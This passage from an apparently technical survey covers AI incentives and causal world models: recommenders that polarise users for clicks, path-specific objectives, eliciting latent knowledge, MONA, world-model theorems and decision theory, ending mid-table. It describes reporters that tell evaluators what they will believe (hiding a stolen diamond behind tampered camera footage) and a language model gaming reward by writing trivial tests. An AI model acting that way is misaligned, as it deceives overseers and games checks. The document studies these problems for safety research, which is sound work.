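The instrumental control incentive in "Agent Incentives" meets this requirement. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent chose d. In a given situation, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

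E[U when X takes the value X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some d. On the left, the agent's actual decision still affects utility in every way that bypasses X. The definition therefore isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X. A graph permits such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility.

### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts. The system chooses posts using a model of a user's original opinions. The posts and her original opinions determine her later opinions. Her clicks depend on the posts and her later opinions, and clicks are the system's utility.

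Two paths lead from the decision to the utility: posts → clicks, and posts → later opinions → clicks. The second path permits an incentive to influence her opinions.

To put numbers on the example, suppose a user with moderate opinions clicks on 30% of mixed posts and 20% of polarising ones, while a user with extreme opinions clicks on 50% of polarising posts. Mixed posts leave a moderate user's opinions unchanged, but polarising posts make them extreme with probability 0.6. The expected click rates for a moderate user are

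- mixed posts: 0.30
- polarising posts: 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.38.

The best policy is to show polarising posts, which gives a rate of 0.38. If these posts left her opinions as mixed posts would have left them, the rate would be 0.20. The difference comes entirely from the posts' effect on her opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

The graph alone shows neither the size nor the direction of this incentive. If extreme users clicked on only 30% of polarising posts, the overall click rate for those posts would be 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.26, and the system would get more clicks from mixed ones.

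Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system not for actual clicks but for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Her later opinions no longer affect the reward, so the path through them disappears. Mixed posts now score 0.30 and polarising posts 0.20, so the system shows mixed posts.

The redesign has several costs:

- Actual clicks fall from 38% to 30%, about a fifth of the total.
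- The system benefits from any error in the prediction model, so it will favour posts whose appeal the model overestimates.
- If the user's interests change for reasons of her own, the system continues to serve the old ones.

Whether the redesign works also depends on how engineers train the prediction model. If they use ordinary logs, in which earlier posts have already polarised many users, the model may predict a click rate of 0.38 for polarising posts, which would restore the system's original behaviour. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own. Regular retraining also creates a new path if engineers update the model every month and reward the system for its results over a year. The path runs from posts through later opinions and the updated model to later rewards.

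### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this redesign. They call part of an environment delicate if designers would struggle to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence over it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. They train the agent to maximise only the effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate parts of the environment.

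Let Z be the delicate variables, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The agent's score for a is

the expected utility of a when Z takes the value it would have had under ā.

If mixed posts are the default, the scores in the recommender example are again 0.30 and 0.20. Using a fixed model of the user's preferences to reward the system is the special case in which Z keeps its initial value.

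In a simple test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. When the score is calculated as if the person stays where he is, pushing him gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short one. It responds to changes in the delicate variable, the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

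Calculating the score can require counterfactual knowledge. With one round of posts and no hidden confounder, experiments are enough, because they can measure opinions under the default posts and click rates for each combination of posts and opinions. With several rounds, a variable such as how often a user visits may directly affect both her clicks and her later opinions. The score then depends on both the visits she makes after the actual posts and the opinions she would have formed after the default posts.

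For example, suppose half of users visit often after the actual posts, and half would visit often after the default posts. Those who visit often become enthusiasts, and enthusiasm is the delicate variable. A user clicks only if she both visits often and is an enthusiast.

- If the same users visit often after either set of posts, the score for the actual posts is 0.5.
- If the two halves are entirely different people, it is 0.
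- If visiting often after one set is unrelated to visiting often after the other, it is 0.25.

All three possibilities predict the same results for every experiment, because no user receives both sets of posts in the first round. The same pairing problem prevented a trial from showing which patients needed treatment. Designers can assume independence, which gives 0.25, or calculate the score in a simulator whose equations they wrote. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest approximations, such as assuming that the delicate variable stays as it is. Even an inaccurate approximation removes the incentive if the assumed value does not depend on the agent's action.

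Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Recommenders with path-specific objectives changed users' preferences less than ordinary ones did, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation strengthens the preference whether or not the recommender has an incentive to strengthen it.

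### Asking about what nobody can check

The recommender's designers removed a path through a variable they wanted to protect. To train a system to answer questions honestly, designers want to add a path so that the reward depends on the fact in question. They cannot do this directly if they cannot observe the fact.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the problem with an imagined building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's defences, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and some plans involve tampering with the camera. To predict the footage accurately, the system must somehow take the tampering into account. Its developers want to train it to say whether the diamond is really there.

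Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to make the problem precise. They rely on these definitions:

- A variable is **observable** at a decision if an arrow leads from it to the decision, so that whoever decides sees its value first. All other variables are **latent**. Developers evaluating an answer have their own observable and latent variables.
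- A **robustly capable** agent has an optimal policy for every distributional shift. An agent here is a map from shifts to policies.
- An answer is **honest** if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. It is **truthful** if it is correct.
- A **training strategy** consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data in the situations available to them, and an algorithm that produces a trained agent.

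An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time and so sometimes sincerely makes the wrong call. But if someone rewards the referee for correct calls, his best policy is still to report what he thinks most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the honest and truthful policies are the same for agents that are capable enough and whose observations determine the right answer. Rewarding true answers would therefore encourage honesty if developers could always tell which answers were true.

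### The impossibility theorem

In practice, an evaluator rewards the answers it believes are true. This makes a second kind of reporter possible, which predicts what the evaluator will believe and reports that. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator, and Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator because the evaluator need not be human. The table compares it with an honest reporter that knows what happened to the diamond.

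| Situation | Evaluator believes | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: a thief takes it in view of the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Later: a thief takes it after replacing the camera feed | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Both reporters give the same answers in training and receive full reward every time. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish between them, and neither would more careful labelling, because all the labels are already correct.

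Labelling mistakes can give a simulator more reward than an honest reporter. Suppose the evaluator always mistakes a glass copy for the diamond, and copies appear in 2% of training cases. An honest reporter then receives a reward in 98% of cases and a simulator in all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this, every robustly capable agent is a simulator. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, because an agent cannot gain by imitating errors it cannot predict.

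Their main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. It makes three assumptions:

- The reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator is right in all the training situations but would be wrong in at least one other.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

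Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce a simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The same policies are optimal for both goals in training, but not in the situation where the evaluator is wrong. Some agent pursues the goal of matching the evaluator optimally in every situation. This agent is robustly capable in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.

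The framework also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world using the same variables, that each question asks for the value of one of these variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The result about learnable mistakes needs further conditions, including that no other variable lies between the agent's answer and its utility in the diagram.

### What the theorem leaves open

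The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues summarise it as showing that no strategy that uses only feedback on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a training algorithm might favour one of two equally successful agents because of its starting point or a bias towards simpler solutions. If it reliably favoured honest reporters, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. Nobody has shown that existing algorithms do this, and Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear which reporter training would find. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce an honest one.

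A strategy could also examine the system's internal state. An honest reporter and a simulator may compute the same answers differently, so feedback on the computation could distinguish the two. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but offer no solution of their own.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* review proposals of this kind from a competition that drew 197 entries. One proposal relies on the idea that an honest reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the robber raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. At that point a simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while an honest reporter still answers "stolen". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the system's internal state changes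 only a little.

The counterexample is a system that stores what it knows as sentences. Inserting "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply. Another proposal penalises reporters that use too many of the system's internal values, but working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer values than working out what is true.

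The Alignment Research Center wanted a strategy that would work in the worst case, so these counterexamples were enough to reject the methods. The methods might still work on the systems people actually train.

### What a trained system pursues

The definitions of incentives concern optimal policies, but a trained system's policy may not be optimal. The system may also have learned a goal that coincided with the reward only in training. For the CoinRun system trained only with coins at the far right, a diagram with the coin as the utility predicts behaviour incorrectly once the coin moves. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly objects that incentive diagrams are descriptive, and argues that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's own decision problem.

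Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that whenever two substantially different goals have the same optimal policies in training, a strategy that does not distinguish between capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Establishing what the system learned therefore requires evidence beyond the diagram, which identifies only what training rewards.

Incentives can still help predict the results of training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a language model that first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program itself. The model earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed them. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, a path leads from the choice of tests to the later reward, so the model could gain by making the tests easy.

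MONA removes this path by training each step only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the consequences, because seeing them would restore the path. In ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced trivial tests, and programs that often failed a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA scored lower on the reward used in ordinary training but did much better on the separate tests.

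This is good evidence that removing a path can change what a system learns, at least in a task designed to make the problem visible. The redesign also has drawbacks. A system trained with MONA cannot learn a good long-term strategy whose value the overseer does not recognise, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA also does not guarantee that the system will never exploit its tests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have acquired such a tendency from something other than its reinforcement learning, and a diagram of that training would not show it.

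## Whether capable agents must have learned a causal model

How a system behaves when its environment changes is evidence of what it learned in training. Suppose the hospital's system still chooses well after the mix of patients and their diseases have changed. It may have learned how these things affect one another, or just rules of thumb that work equally well without a causal model.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than this. It shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a regulator that does the same thing in every state could satisfy it. Richens and Everitt prove a more demanding result, that an agent that keeps its regret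 low across a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their theorem concerns what an agent has to know to change its policy well, whereas the adaptation test for agency checks whether the policy changes when its effects change.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt use a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. Their theorem rests on these premises:

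- The agent has low regret after every local intervention on the environment and every mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that refers only to that variable, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies several interventions, each with a given probability.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The model contains every common cause of its variables, although the agent need not observe them all.
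- The agent's decision does not influence any other variable that affects the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- Whoever reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices already knows the utility function.

Under these premises, an optimal agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. The result holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, so it never affects which decision is best.

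In the original hospital, treating everyone is best however many patients are severely ill, which violates the premise that no single policy is always best. In the later version, treatment lowers recovery among mild cases from 0.8 to 0.7. A system that cannot see severity should treat everyone only if more than a third of patients are severely ill, because treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.2 in severe cases and lowers it by 0.1 in mild ones. To choose well after any shift, the system must know how the shift affects the share of severe cases.

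The premise about the agent's decision is more restrictive. Prediction and classification usually satisfy it, since labelling a picture does not change what the picture shows, but most control tasks and most reinforcement learning do not. The hospital satisfies it only if recovery is the utility itself. In that case, the recovery rates with and without treatment are part of the utility function, which the reconstruction takes as given. If recovery is a variable in the environment, treatment influences it and the theorem does not apply. Either way, the theorem does not imply that the system has learned whether the treatment works. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks that violate this premise, because they use it mainly to simplify the proofs.

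### Finding the point where the agent switches

The proof gives a procedure for working out the causal model from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly. In a simple version with invented numbers, patients may have an infection (X), inflammation (Y), or both. A painkiller affects neither condition, but it is worth +1 to a patient with inflammation and, because of side effects, −1 to a patient without it. The agent cannot see either condition, but it knows what experimenters have done to each group of patients.

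Suppose infection leads to inflammation with probability 0.8. If the experimenters infect everyone in a group, giving the painkiller has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so an optimal system gives it. An observer learns from this choice only that the probability is above one half.

To find the exact figure, the experimenters use a mixture. With probability q they infect a patient, and otherwise they remove any inflammation, in which case the painkiller is certain to be worth −1. Its expected value is now

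0.6q − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1,

which is zero when q = 0.625. The system withholds the painkiller when q is lower than this and gives it when q is higher. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the probability p of inflammation can vary q until the choice switches, and then solve

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 0, so p = 1 / (2q) = 0.8.

The same method works for patients whom the experimenters keep free of infection. If their probability of inflammation is 0.3, the system withholds the painkiller. The experimenters then mix this intervention with one that gives patients inflammation, and the system's decision switches at q = 0.71. The observer can calculate the 0.3 from this value. Since infecting patients raises the probability of inflammation from 0.3 to 0.8, infection causes inflammation.

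The observer can also use the system's choices to work out how common the infection is. Suppose the observer finds in the same way that 40% of patients have inflammation when nobody intervenes. If s is the share of patients with the infection, then 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.4, so s is 0.2. The general proof works backwards like this, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

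The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because an agent's best choices under interventions provide information about interventions. Surprisingly, the observer sees only one variable, the decision, and can still reconstruct the relations among variables that neither the observer nor the agent has seen.

### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents are not optimal. In the example, a system with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, since the wrong choice lowers expected utility very little in that range. The observer's estimate of p would then lie between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in each estimated probability grows at most in proportion to the regret. The reconstructed graph may leave out weak influences, but it never includes an arrow that is not in the true graph.

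They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after any soft intervention, including for a different utility function. Learning to adapt to the shifts in the theorem therefore requires the same information as learning an approximate causal model.

Richens and Everitt tested how well the method tolerates mistakes by simulating 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions met its regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the correct direction of influence in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. These agents followed a formula, so the simulation tests the method but doesn't show whether training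 produces agents that satisfy the premises.

### The causal question inside a prediction task

The theorem limits what a system can learn from ordinary data. Suppose 20% of patients have an infection, but 80% of patients with a high temperature do. A system learns from patient records to predict infection from temperature. Then the heating gets stuck on, and everyone's temperature reading is high.

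If infection causes high temperature, a high reading no longer gives any information about infection, and the best prediction for every patient is "not infected", which is right 80% of the time. If high temperature causes infection, the best prediction is "infected". The records fit both graphs equally well, so a system that reliably makes the right prediction after such shifts must have got the direction of the arrow from another source, such as an assumption in its design or data collected after the change.

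Richens and Everitt conclude that this kind of prediction task contains a hidden causal discovery problem. Results about which graphs can be inferred from which data therefore limit how well a system of any architecture can adapt. The theorem implies that a system trained on many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, but it cannot learn one that its training data do not determine.

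### Must the agent be told what has changed?

Agents rarely receive an exact description of how their environment has changed. Richens and Everitt defend the premise that they do by arguing that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that performs well without a description could also perform well with one by ignoring it, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier task requires.

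The argument is valid, but it applies to few agents, because most uninformed agents do not satisfy its main premise of low regret after every shift. Without a description of the shift, the painkiller system cannot distinguish a ward where everyone has inflammation from one where nobody does, so it has to make the same choice in both and will be wrong in one. An uninformed agent can therefore have low regret after every shift only if its observations reveal what it needs to know about the shift.

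An agent might instead learn about the shift from experience in the new environment. The theorem still applies if the agent ends up with a good policy each time, but the causal information may then come from the new data. A system that retrains from scratch in every ward could satisfy the premise without knowing anything about infection and inflammation beforehand. The claim that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model is strongest for an agent that adapts immediately, using only what it already knows and a description of the change. Richens and Everitt say they have this case in mind, and give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor knows this but cannot experiment on the patients, so must already know how the treatment affects their diseases.

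Such an agent must also understand the description. "Half of these patients have had their inflammation removed" is useful only to a system that already has some concept of inflammation. The theorem assumes this understanding and does not explain how an agent acquires it.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. It shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, each with several steps, must have learned to predict what its actions do. In this theorem the goals vary and the environment stays fixed, the reverse of the earlier one.

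The phrase "world model" is ambiguous. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses ranging from learned simulators to video generators, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate, within a stated error, of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

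The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. The error in the reconstructed model is then at most

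√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true transition probability.

The proof again looks for a point where the agent switches. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.3. An observer gives the robot the goal of pushing the door 20 times and having it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options. When k is 5, "more than 5" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.58. When k is 6, "at most 6" is better, with a probability of 0.61. An optimal robot therefore switches at 6, and the observer correctly estimates the door's probability of opening as 6/20, or 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 could choose either option when k is 5, because the worse one succeeds 71% as often as the better one, so the observer might instead estimate 0.25.

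The table gives the bound on the error for several cases.

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

The guarantee is weak at depth 11, where an event that happens half the time could appear in the reconstructed model with any probability from 0.26 to 0.74. Reducing the maximum error to 0.01 would require competence at goals with more than 5,500 steps. But even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on sufficiently long goals.

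In the last row, the maximum error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about a transition that happens 1% of the time. This matters for safety because the transition could be a fatal reaction to a drug, and an agent competent at 101-step goals may not know the reaction is possible.

The theorem requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal up to a given depth, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents that fell short of this requirement, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

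### Short horizons and simultaneous causes

The result does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. Suppose the robot wants the door to be open at the next moment. Pushing opens it with probability 0.3 and waiting never does, so pushing is the best action. Pushing would also be best if the probability were 0.01 or 0.9, so the robot's choice reveals almost nothing about the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all immediate goals without its choices placing any useful limit on the transition probabilities, so such an agent can act optimally without a world model.

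Transition probabilities also do not determine some causal relations. Suppose the state of a ward records whether a patient has an infection and whether she has inflammation. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination tomorrow, given today's state and the action taken. If infection and inflammation tend to occur together tomorrow, the infection may cause the inflammation within the day, or the inflammation may cause the infection. A causal graph with either direction can produce the same transition probabilities.

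An agent that plans with its usual actions does not need to know which graph is correct. The difference between the graphs matters if someone intervenes in a new way, for example by preventing tomorrow's infection directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that even exact transition probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. The probabilities describe each action separately, so they do not determine how the results of two actions are paired, just as a trial does not reveal which patients needed their treatment. An agent could therefore satisfy the premises of the 2025 theorem and still lack the information that the measures of harm require.

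### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The guarantee is also looser for these agents. For a transition probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 201, the maximum error is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that does not randomise.

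The goals can also be simpler than those in the original proof. The observer can let the robot choose between two goals, that the door opens on the first push or that it stays shut for the first m pushes. If each push has a 0.3 probability of opening the door, the second goal has probabilities of 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24 for m from 1 to 4. An optimal robot therefore chooses the second goal until m reaches 4, then switches to the first. That switch is enough to show that the probability of a push opening the door is between 0.28 and 0.32.

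Strangely, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. To succeed at the goals in the proof, the agent only needs to make the right first move, which contains all the knowledge that the proof extracts, and then act at random until it has tried the action often enough.

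This exposes a weakness in both versions of the theorem. Their test goals are questions about transition probabilities posed as tasks, so an agent that answers them correctly unsurprisingly has that information. An agent could be very good at running a hospital or writing software and bad at these artificial goals. The experiment with 20 states suggests that the method tolerates many failures, but failures on exactly the goals the observer uses would be harder to tolerate. Cifuentes also notes that an agent need not know the true states if its goals refer only to what it can observe, and that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

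Nayebi considers goals about observations, where an agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will produce a given observation. The results require only that the agent's regret be low on average over some set of bets. Such an agent must usually choose the right side of any bet that is not close to even. But an event with a probability of 0.6 and one with a probability of 0.9 call for the same bet, so an observer cannot infer the probabilities from simple bets. The observer can recover them by offering choices between the event and lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

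The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two patients look identical today, but because of the drugs they received yesterday, one will recover with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that bets on whether each patient will recover, but has forgotten yesterday, must place the same bet on both. It will win 50% of the time on average, when it could have won 80%, so it loses 37.5% of its possible success. An agent with lower regret must remember something about yesterday's drugs. Nayebi emphasises that such conclusions depend on the tasks. If no task depends on the difference between two histories, no theorem of this kind can show that the agent remembers it.

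### Information in a policy and models in use

These theorems prove that someone could calculate a model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent stores such a model and consults it when choosing. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

One version of the painkiller system stores the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 and calculates the painkiller's expected value for each group of patients. Another stores only the switching points, such as 0.625 and 0.71, and compares each new mixture with them. Both make the same choices, so an observer can recover the same causal model from either, even though only the first stores the probabilities.

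The systems differ when the payoffs change. Suppose a new painkiller is worth +1 to patients with inflammation and −3 to the others. For infected patients, its expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The first system can calculate this and give the drug, while the second has no switching point for the new payoffs. Its old switching points contain the information needed to work one out, but the system has no way to do so.

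This weakens one of the literature's more ambitious suggestions, that learned causal models could explain how narrow training produces general competence. The theorems show that the agent has the necessary information, but it also needs some way to use that information for new purposes. Memory limits give some reason to expect agents to have one in practice, because storing one model usually takes less memory than storing a separate rule for every shift and goal. However, neither theorem includes a limit on memory.

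Looking inside the system can provide the missing evidence. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is evidence that the network used the representation. Reconstructing a representation from behaviour alone could not provide such evidence.

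Reconstruction does not require access to the network's internal states, which companies may keep private, but it needs a great many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, each of which requires its own series of goals. Richens and colleagues hope that better algorithms could extract models from capable agents so that people can check the agents' plans. Nobody could list all the states of a real hospital, so such algorithms would first need a simpler description of the environment.

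### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Even if a capable agent's policy contains a causal model, extensive observation may not let people predict what the agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assumed that a world model guides the agent and derived bounds on how it could behave in environments where nobody has yet observed it.

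The painkiller example shows why such bounds can be wide. In ordinary conditions 40% of patients have inflammation, so the system withholds the drug. An observer learns from this that the system acts as if the figure is below one half. Suppose an epidemic then infects every patient. A system in whose model infection causes inflammation with probability 0.8 will start giving the drug, while one in whose model the two conditions are unrelated will continue to withhold it. Both systems behaved identically before the epidemic, and watching them for longer under ordinary conditions would not have distinguished them.

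The reconstruction theorems do not remove this limit, because they require observing the agent under a large set of shifts or goals. An evaluator who could safely try all of these would need predictions much less. The theorems are more useful if the evaluator can describe hypothetical shifts to the agent and record its choices, provided that it would choose the same way if the shifts were real.

The agent's model may also be wrong. Richens and colleagues show that if we assume the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, rather than according to the real environment, their procedure recovers the agent's beliefs, including the false ones. This version is more useful for predicting behaviour, but an evaluator can check its assumption only indirectly.

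### Evidence from language models

Language models seem natural candidates for having learned causal models, since they handle a wide range of tasks. Zhu observes that their training text contains many descriptions of actions and consequences, so learning to predict the next word can teach a model what follows from an action, or which action probably led to a result. Such text includes the results of experiments, as the earlier work on passive learning showed.

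Matej Zečević and colleagues took the sceptical view in 2023, calling language models "causal parrots". They argued that a model that correctly says altitude affects temperature may only be repeating a causal fact that people have often written down. Richens and Everitt note that language models had achieved the best results at the time on some tests of causal reasoning, and that researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning.

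In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two sets of test questions designed to make memorised facts less useful. CLadder describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words, and asks a yes-or-no question from one of the three levels of the causal hierarchy. Some of its stories contradict common sense or use invented words. GPT-4 answered fewer than two-thirds of the questions correctly when asked directly. Corr2Cause lists which abstract variables are correlated or independent, and asks whether a causal claim follows. The 17 models in the original study scored close to chance. Further training on similar questions raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, which suggests that the models had learned features of the wording.

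These scores come from models that are several generations old, so they are poor evidence about current systems. The tests also measure something different from what the theorems describe. CLadder supplies the graph and asks for a calculation, so a model could answer every question correctly without having learned how any real environment works. A person who has never studied probability may fail the test and still know that moving a barometer needle will not cause a storm.

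A test closer to the theorems would let a model learn about an unfamiliar environment, describe a change to it, and ask for a decision. The tester could then vary the change until the decision switches, calculate the probabilities that the switching points imply, and compare them with the true ones. Invented variables would make memorised facts useless. To check whether the model had only learned a separate rule for each decision, the tester could introduce new payoffs, as with the second painkiller, and see whether the decisions still imply the same probabilities. Nayebi suggests that choices between events and lotteries could be a practical way to study advanced agents, because the tester can repeat them for any history and any event without assuming anything about how the environment changes.

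## Causal models in decision theory

An agent with an accurate causal model still needs a rule for using it to choose. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should maximise expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate it when a choice carries information about things it does not affect. The agent could treat its choice as evidence, as an intervention on its action, or as an intervention on its policy.

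### Three formulas

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express all three options using mechanised causal models, which include a variable for the agent's policy. Let D be the agent's action, M_D its policy, O what it observes before acting, and U its utility. The theories then recommend maximising different quantities:

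- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** E[U | D = d, O = o], over actions d
- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** E[U | do(D = d), O = o], over actions d
- **Functional decision theory (FDT):** E[U | do(M_D = m)], over policies m

EDT recommends the action that it would be the best news to learn you had taken. CDT recommends the action with the best effects because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

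Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends choosing as if one were deciding for every system that runs the same decision procedure. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* illustrates the idea with voting. Someone considering staying home on election day can calculate the result as if only her own vote would change, or as if everyone who reasons as she does would also stay home.

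### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A player may take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor has been right in 99% of past cases.

In the causal graph, the player's policy influences both her action and the prediction, and these two determine her winnings. Under EDT, her action is evidence about her policy and therefore about the prediction:

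- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. It would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

CDT intervenes on the action, which removes the arrow from policy to action, so the action no longer carries information about the prediction. If p is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, the expected winnings are

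- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better whatever p is. FDT instead intervenes on the policy and leaves both of the policy's arrows in place. The expected winnings are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so FDT recommends taking one box.

### If causal reasoning is rational, why doesn't it pay?

Players who follow EDT usually leave with a million dollars, and players who follow CDT rarely do. Supporters of EDT take this as evidence that CDT gives bad advice. David Lewis replied in 1981 that the predictor rewards irrational players, and that rational players never had the chance to take the million.

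Suppose 500 players take one box and 500 take both. The table shows the typical results.

| Opaque box | Players taking one box | Each wins | Players taking both | Each wins |
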